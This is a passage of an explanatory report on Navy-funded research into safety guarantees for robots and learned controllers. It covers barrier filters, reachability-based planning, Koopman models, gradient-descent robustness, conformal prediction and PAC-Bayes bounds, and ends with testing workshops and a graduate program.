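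Emam and colleagues therefore added a disturbance to the model to represent wheel-speed errors of up to a fifth of the maximum speed. The filter has to guard against every error within that limit, but it only needs to check the four extreme combinations for the two wheels, because the worst case is always among them. The team then had 22 robots repeatedly cross a circle to the opposite side, with all their paths meeting in the middle. At least one pair was too close for a total of 138 seconds with the original filter, compared with zero seconds with the new one. The average computing time rose only from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds.

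This is better evidence than a single demonstration because the researchers ran the same task with and without the change. But as with the funnels, the guarantee holds only while disturbances stay within the assumed limit.

### A stop in every plan

A barrier filter corrects one command at a time. In *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018) safeguard whole plans instead. Their method, reachability-based trajectory design, is for ground robots that discover obstacles as they drive. The University of Michigan researchers credit an ONR award, Ford and the National Science Foundation, but do not name an ONR program.

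Before the robot drives, a computer calculates a reachable set for a continuous family of trajectories, whereas a funnel library offers a fixed list of maneuvers. Parameters such as speed and rate of turn describe each trajectory, and the set includes the robot's error in following it. During the drive, the planner represents each obstacle by points along its edge, spaced closely enough that the robot cannot slip between them. The planner rules out the parameters that might bring the robot to any of these points, then picks the best of those that remain.

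Every plan is long enough for the robot to stop. While the robot carries out the first part of one plan, the planner looks for the next. If it finds none in time, the robot brakes within the area already shown to be clear for the current plan. A robot that starts with a safe plan therefore always has another safe plan or a safe stop, provided its sensors see far enough ahead.

Kousik and colleagues compared this method with two others on 1,000 random simulated courses for each of two robots, a two-wheeled Segway and a small car called the Rover. One of the other methods builds a tree of randomly sampled trajectories, and the other, predictive control, optimizes a new trajectory each time. All three methods had half a second to compute each plan.

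| Robot | Planner | Reached the goal | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | Reachability-based | 96.3% | 0% |
| Segway | Random tree | 78.2% | 2.4% |
| Segway | Predictive control | 0% | 0% |
| Rover | Reachability-based | 95.4% | 0% |
| Rover | Random tree | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Rover | Predictive control | 0% | 0% |

The random-tree planner crashed when it got close to an obstacle, found no new plan and tried to brake without a guarantee that it had room to stop. Predictive control was too slow to make progress. On the Rover's simpler road, the random-tree planner reached the goal slightly more often than the reachability-based planner, which sometimes did not take gaps that were probably wide enough.

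The simulated robots followed the model exactly and always knew their position, so the zero crashes in simulation show only that the software carried out the proof correctly in those trials. Kousik and colleagues ran far fewer trials on real robots. The Rover drove at 1 to 1.5 meters per second toward cardboard boxes it had not seen before. The team filmed eight runs in one take and reports no crashes in 18 more, a result still compatible with a crash rate of about 15%. The whole safety argument depends on the robot being able to stop, but the team checked the Rover's braking only by experiment and did not prove it.

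### Bad estimates, deadlock and nowhere to stop

All these safeguards rely on an estimate of the vehicle's position. If the robot near the wall overestimates its distance by 10 centimeters, the filter still allows 0.1 meters per second at contact, and the robot hits the wall after about 1.8 seconds. Subtracting 10 centimeters from every reading prevents this, provided the error never exceeds 10 centimeters. Kousik and colleagues similarly enlarge obstacles to cover a position error of 0.1 meters, the largest they saw on the Segway. Wang and colleagues tracked their robots with motion capture, and the Robotarium uses an overhead camera, so neither setup tested the filter with a robot's own sensors.

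A ship or aircraft has no such outside help, and its sensors may degrade during a mission. Costello used 729 simulations with different errors in a radar and an infrared sensor to fit equations that predict the resulting position error at 10 and 20 nautical miles. A designer could use equations like these to decide how much margin to add and when the sensors are too poor for the safeguard to work.

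Robots can also block each other. If two robots meet head-on, the smallest correction to a "straight ahead" command is to slow down, and the barrier condition does not favor turning aside, so they may stop face to face and stay there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such deadlocks, in which the robots are safe but cannot finish the job. Emam and colleagues reduced the problem by making the filter prefer changes in direction to changes in speed. A robot on its own can also get stuck. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites earlier work on unwanted resting points that barrier filters create.

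*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, November 2026) gives a more complete answer. It specifies how much each robot yields to each other robot and derives conditions under which deadlock cannot occur. Its filter may violate the barrier condition by a limited amount, which a larger safety margin offsets. Tuning cannot remove the part of the violation caused by the robots' limited braking. The evidence so far is a proof and simulations, some with robots that fail.

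When many robots are close together, the safety conditions for different pairs may also conflict, leaving no command that satisfies them all. Wang and colleagues designed their filter to steer the robots back to safety after a violation, but they acknowledge that safety-critical systems need a guarantee that a permissible command always exists. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) addresses this problem for robots with different dynamics and limited controls.

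The hardest case for the Navy is a vehicle that cannot stop safely. Kousik and colleagues assume that obstacles stand still, so a parked robot is safe. But a fixed-wing aircraft falls if it stops, and a ship with its engines off drifts with the wind and current. The theory requires only a backup that keeps the vehicle within the safe set, and the F-16's roll and climb shows that such a maneuver can work in the air. However, that system only has to save the aircraft until the pilot wakes up. An unmanned aircraft needs a maneuver it can sustain, such as circling in clear airspace, which it can do only until its fuel runs out.

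*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) partly addresses this problem for cars. Earlier filters mainly prevent immediate dangers such as collisions, but this one also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle enough budget to reach its checkpoints and avoid restricted areas. For teams of robots with different abilities, *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) bases its filter on whether each robot can still recover with a backup. It leaves deadlock, safety in continuous time, and updating the robots' models while they operate for future work.

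## What can be guaranteed or tested when the system learns?

A safety filter can keep a learned controller from causing collisions, but it cannot show that the controller will do its job. In 2021 ONR funded Control and Learning Enabled Verifiable Robust AI (CLEVR-AI), a five-year, $7.5 million MURI project on the learning itself, under the topic "A Dynamics and Control Theory of Safe, Cognitive and Learning Systems". Mario Sznaier of Northeastern University leads the project.

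Ramjug (2021), in *AI can't land a plane on the Hudson River in an emergency*, names Octavia Camps, Milad Siami and Eduardo Sontag as the other Northeastern members. The eight-person team also has members from Michigan, Johns Hopkins and Berkeley, and includes biologists who study how electric fish sense their surroundings. Sznaier told Ramjug that the Navy "has a large program on the science of autonomy" and that the team was pushing its boundaries, which is fair evidence that the project belongs to the program.

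Sznaier illustrated the problem with the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines. He said the AI of 2021 could not have made that landing because nobody had trained it to. A drone damaged by gunfire would similarly have to work out in flight whether it could finish the mission and get home.

Necmiye Ozay, who leads Michigan's $900,000 share, wants to know when machine learning is enough and when engineers need control theory. Control theory can sometimes rule out a design in advance. For example, parallel parking with limited sensors requires remembering which stage of the maneuver the car has reached. According to the University of Michigan, a feedforward neural network lacks that memory.

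### Two results on learned models and controllers

Two papers by team members acknowledge ONR grant N00014-21-1-2431. The number suggests a 2021 award, so this is probably the CLEVR-AI grant, although neither paper names the project.

One paper is about a kind of learned model called a Koopman representation. It describes a vehicle's state x in new coordinates z = F(x) that follow a linear rule, dz/dt = Az, because linear systems are much easier to predict and verify than nonlinear ones. A program can learn the representation from recorded motion, but it captures the vehicle's full behavior only if F is one-to-one, so that each z corresponds to a single state.

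In *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023) prove that this is often impossible for a system that can settle in more than one way. A boat, for example, can float stably upright or capsized. Under mild conditions, any continuous F gives both states the same z, so they are indistinguishable in the linear model.

One of their example systems shows why:

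dx/dt = x(1 − x²)/(1 + x²)

The system is at rest at −1, 0 and 1, which stand for capsized, the tipping point and upright. If x starts just above 0, it approaches 1 forward in time and 0 backward in time. Because F is continuous, z would have to approach F(1) forward in time and F(0) backward. But a linear system cannot move from one resting point to another, because any motion that dies away forward in time grows without limit backward. So z cannot move at all, and F(0) = F(1). The same argument with x starting just below 0 gives F(0) = F(−1).

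Liu and colleagues show that more data does not help, because learned coordinates also end up merging the states as samples become more numerous and more closely spaced. An F that jumps at the tipping point can avoid the problem, and so can a smooth F for some unusual systems that do not meet the theorem's conditions. Engineers are usually advised to learn a separate model for each region of starting states from which the system settles in the same way, but they can do this only if they already know that the boat can capsize.

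The other paper, *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is about a controller that is still learning. Many learning programs use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a controller's settings in the direction that reduces a measure of poor performance. On a real vehicle, the program has to estimate that direction from noisy measurements. Cui, Jiang and colleagues study how large the errors in that estimate can get before learning goes wrong.

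Their main application is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimizes a mix of squared deviation and squared effort. Suppose a vehicle's deviation x grows by itself and the controller pushes back in proportion, so that dx/dt = x + u and u = −kx. The vehicle is stable only if k is greater than 1. For a starting deviation of 1, the total cost and its slope are

J(k) = (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)), dJ/dk = 1/2 − 1/(k − 1)²

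The best k is about 2.41, where the slope is zero. If the estimated slope is never off by more than 0.1 and the steps are small enough, learning ends with k between about 2.29 and 2.58. But because the true slope never exceeds 0.5, an estimate that is always 0.6 too low is negative for every k, and the program keeps raising k forever.

Cui and colleagues prove the general version. If the errors stay below a certain limit and the step size is suitable, every controller the learning rule produces stabilizes the system, and learning ends close to the best controller, closer when the errors are smaller. The proof applies to linear systems, however, and someone still has to show that the errors stay below the limit.

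### Reachable sets from partial knowledge

ONR also paid for work on computing reachable sets when engineers know only part of a system. It granted Stony Brook University $349,675 for *Scalable verification of autonomous systems using gray-box reachability*, which ran from January 2022 to January 2025. The grant record does not describe the method beyond the title.

In general, a white-box method needs the system's full equations, and a black-box method uses only recorded inputs and outputs. A gray-box method uses what engineers know from physics or design and estimates the rest from data.

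A boat coasting to a stop with its engine off can be modeled by the equation dv/dt = −cv, where v is the speed and c measures drag. Trial runs show that c is between 0.4 and 0.6 per second. The stopping distance is v/c, so a boat moving at 2 meters per second stops after 3.3 to 5 meters. The equation also predicts that the boat needs 6.7 to 10 meters at 4 meters per second, a speed nobody tested. A black-box method would have little basis for that prediction. However, the equation has no term for a current. If a current carries the boat forward at half a meter per second, the boat will drift past the 5-meter mark however well the engineers have measured c.

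Sometimes the learned component is the part that engineers know exactly. If a neural network steers the boat, they have all its weights and can calculate bounds on its output. Consider a tiny network with input x and output u:

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5), h₂ = max(0, 1.5 − x), u = h₁ + h₂

If x is between 0.9 and 1.1, then h₁ and h₂ are both between 0.4 and 0.6, so u must be between 0.8 and 1.2. The bound covers every input in the range, but it is loose. The calculation ignores that h₂ falls as h₁ rises, which keeps u at exactly 1. In a control loop, each output affects the next input, so the looseness can build up until the reachable set is too large to be useful.

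A small change to an image can make a network mistake a panda for a vulture, a weakness that the CLEVR-AI team wants to understand. Such bounds address this weakness because they can show that the answer stays the same under small changes, but they cannot show that the answer was right.

When engineers have no equations for a system, they can learn a linear Koopman model of it and compute the model's reachable set, as in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021). *Koopman-inspired Implicit Backward Reachable Sets for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2023) addresses the reverse problem of finding the states from which a system can reach a given target. The 2021 paper predates the Stony Brook grant, and neither paper is known to have resulted from it.

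A learned model makes errors, so its reachable set needs a margin. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical way to choose one. Suppose engineers make 99 test runs, record the model's largest error in each, and take the 95th smallest of these errors as the margin. If the next run happens under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within the margin.

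That guarantee applies to runs overall, so the set may exclude the dangerous ones. If the boat capsizes in 3% of runs, a 95% reachable set may include none of those runs.

### Guarantees for new environments

Anirudha Majumdar, who developed funnels with Tedrake, later looked for guarantees that would still hold when a learned controller was used in new surroundings. Some earlier guarantees depended on the size and spacing of obstacles, and Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) cite the funnel work as an example. They write in *PAC-Bayes Control* that real environments rarely meet such conditions. They instead use statistics to address how well a robot that has practiced in N randomly sampled environments will do on average in new ones of the same kind. They credit an ONR award but do not name a program.

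The robot's training record is too optimistic, because a controller that did best out of many may have been partly lucky. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") corrects for this with a penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)]

Here P is a probability distribution from which the robot draws its controller. C_S(P) is the average cost in the N training environments, and C_D(P) is the expected cost in new environments from the same source. Costs range from 0 to 1. If a crash has a cost of 1 and a safe run has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the crash rate.

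P₀ is the distribution the designers chose before seeing any training environments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training has moved P from P₀. If the designers start with 50 equally likely controllers and training puts all the probability on one, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9.

Suppose N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and the divergence is 10. The logarithm is about 8.75, so the penalty is √(18.75/2,000), or about 0.097. If the robot crashed in 5% of training runs, the designers can be 99% confident that its crash rate in new environments is at most 14.7%.

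A tighter version of the bound finds the largest q for which

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N

where p is the training cost. For the same numbers, it gives a crash rate of at most 10.4%. Majumdar and colleagues use the simpler bound for training and the tighter one for the guarantees they report.

The method was tested on three tasks. A simulated ground robot drove at 2.5 meters per second among 20 to 40 cylinders, using 20 distance readings to steer. A simulated arm used a neural network and depth images to choose how to grasp objects. A 75-gram drone flew for five seconds at 2 meters per second in a netted area with obstacles.

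| Task | Training cases | Guaranteed success | Success in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Ground robot | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Ground robot | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Grasping arm | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

The guarantees held in the simulations, and the guarantee for the ground robot came close to its actual performance as the training set grew. The penalty also improved learning. A similar grasping network trained without it succeeded on only about 78% of new objects.

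The drone flights are weaker evidence. Eighteen successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. The training environments were simulated, so the guarantee formally covers only the simulation. The drone also had no obstacle sensor. Instead, a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

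The bound holds for every P at once, which is useful for a system that keeps learning. If the controller changes after training, engineers can run the new version in the same simulated environments and calculate a new guarantee without collecting more environments. For the ground robot, 1,000 simulations of a controller take about ten seconds.

Still, a guaranteed success rate of 88% is far below what an aircraft needs. With a divergence of 10 and 99% confidence, even the tighter bound requires about 24 million training environments without a crash to show a crash rate below one in a million. That is several times what a fixed controller would need in ordinary testing. A computer could run that many of the ground-robot simulations in under three days for each controller. Making the simulated environments resemble the ones the robot will meet is harder.

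### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that future conditions resemble those that engineers sampled or modeled. PAC-Bayes bounds require new environments to come from the same distribution as the training set, and conformal prediction requires new runs to be comparable to earlier ones. A gray-box calculation can extend beyond the data, but only where its equation remains valid.

Majumdar and colleagues partly address this by letting the distribution of environments change, as long as its divergence from the training distribution is at most a chosen number B. To limit the crash rate in service, they reuse the left side of the tighter bound, with that rate as p, the earlier limit as q, and B on the right. In the example with a limit of 10.4%, setting B to 0.0819 raises the limit to about 25%.

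They used that value of B in an experiment with a simulated robot that trained mostly among small obstacles and then faced larger ones. The obstacles' average radius differed by 11 centimeters, or 41% of the robot's own radius. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary guarantee was 93% success under the training conditions, and the guarantee that allowed for change was 80.3%. The robot succeeded in about 91.8% of the changed environments, so the guarantee that allowed for change held but was cautious. More training data cannot remove the part of the gap that comes from B.

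The researchers could calculate B because they designed both sets of obstacles. A navy would have to guess it for waters it has not visited. The remedy can cover a change in how often familiar conditions occur, but not a condition that training could never have produced, such as Sznaier's double engine failure. The obstacles in the experiment had radii between 0.1 and 1.1 meters. If even a tiny share of the new ones had a radius of 2 meters, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would provide no assurance.

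Another response is to add a verified backup maneuver, as in runtime assurance. Majumdar and colleagues object that requiring one can make a robot extremely conservative. But a backup maneuver does not depend on how often each kind of environment occurs, so it can complement a statistical guarantee.

### Training the testers

No method removes these assumptions, so someone has to test whether they hold. ONR has therefore funded people who do this testing as well as mathematical work. The University of Maryland announced in October 2025, in *New Initiatives Push Toward Safe & Reliable Autonomous Systems*, that ONR had given its MATRIX Lab a grant for a workshop and a graduate program. Donald Costello, who analyzed the AACUS flights in his dissertation, leads the graduate program and organized the workshop with Brian Weiss of the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and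 Security. The announcement does not identify the ONR program that funded the grant.

More than 100 people from government, industry and universities attended the workshop on February 4, 2026. According to the University of Maryland, Kamel Saidi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology warned that systems can do well in controlled tests and still fail in unpredictable settings. Panelists discussing how much testing is enough agreed that some risk will always remain and that someone must define how much is acceptable. A PAC-Bayes bound may guarantee 88.6% success, but someone must still decide whether that rate is good enough.

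Participants then drew up plans for filling gaps in research. They called for facilities in which testers can evaluate new technology, and for measures and accepted ways of showing compliance when no human interacts with the system. They also noted that the field has no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "autonomy" and "AI". These are the views of practitioners and not experimental findings, but they show that testers lack some quite basic tools. The organizers promised a report with recommendations, which they have since published, according to the University of Maryland MATRIX Lab's *DTEVV Workshop* page. (DTEVV stands for development, test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

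A pilot group began classes in the graduate program in fall 2025, and the state's higher education commission has approved the certificate, according to the University of Maryland's *New Graduate Program Teaches Real-World Autonomy Skills* (2026). Costello says most professionals now learn to assess such systems by trial and error on the job. The Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, which tests naval aircraft, helped design the curriculum. The University of Maryland's *Program Overview* lists four courses worth 12 credits. Their topics include computer vision and the evaluation of perception, which is largely taken for granted in the proofs about funnels and filters. The first students are due to receive their certificates in May 2027.
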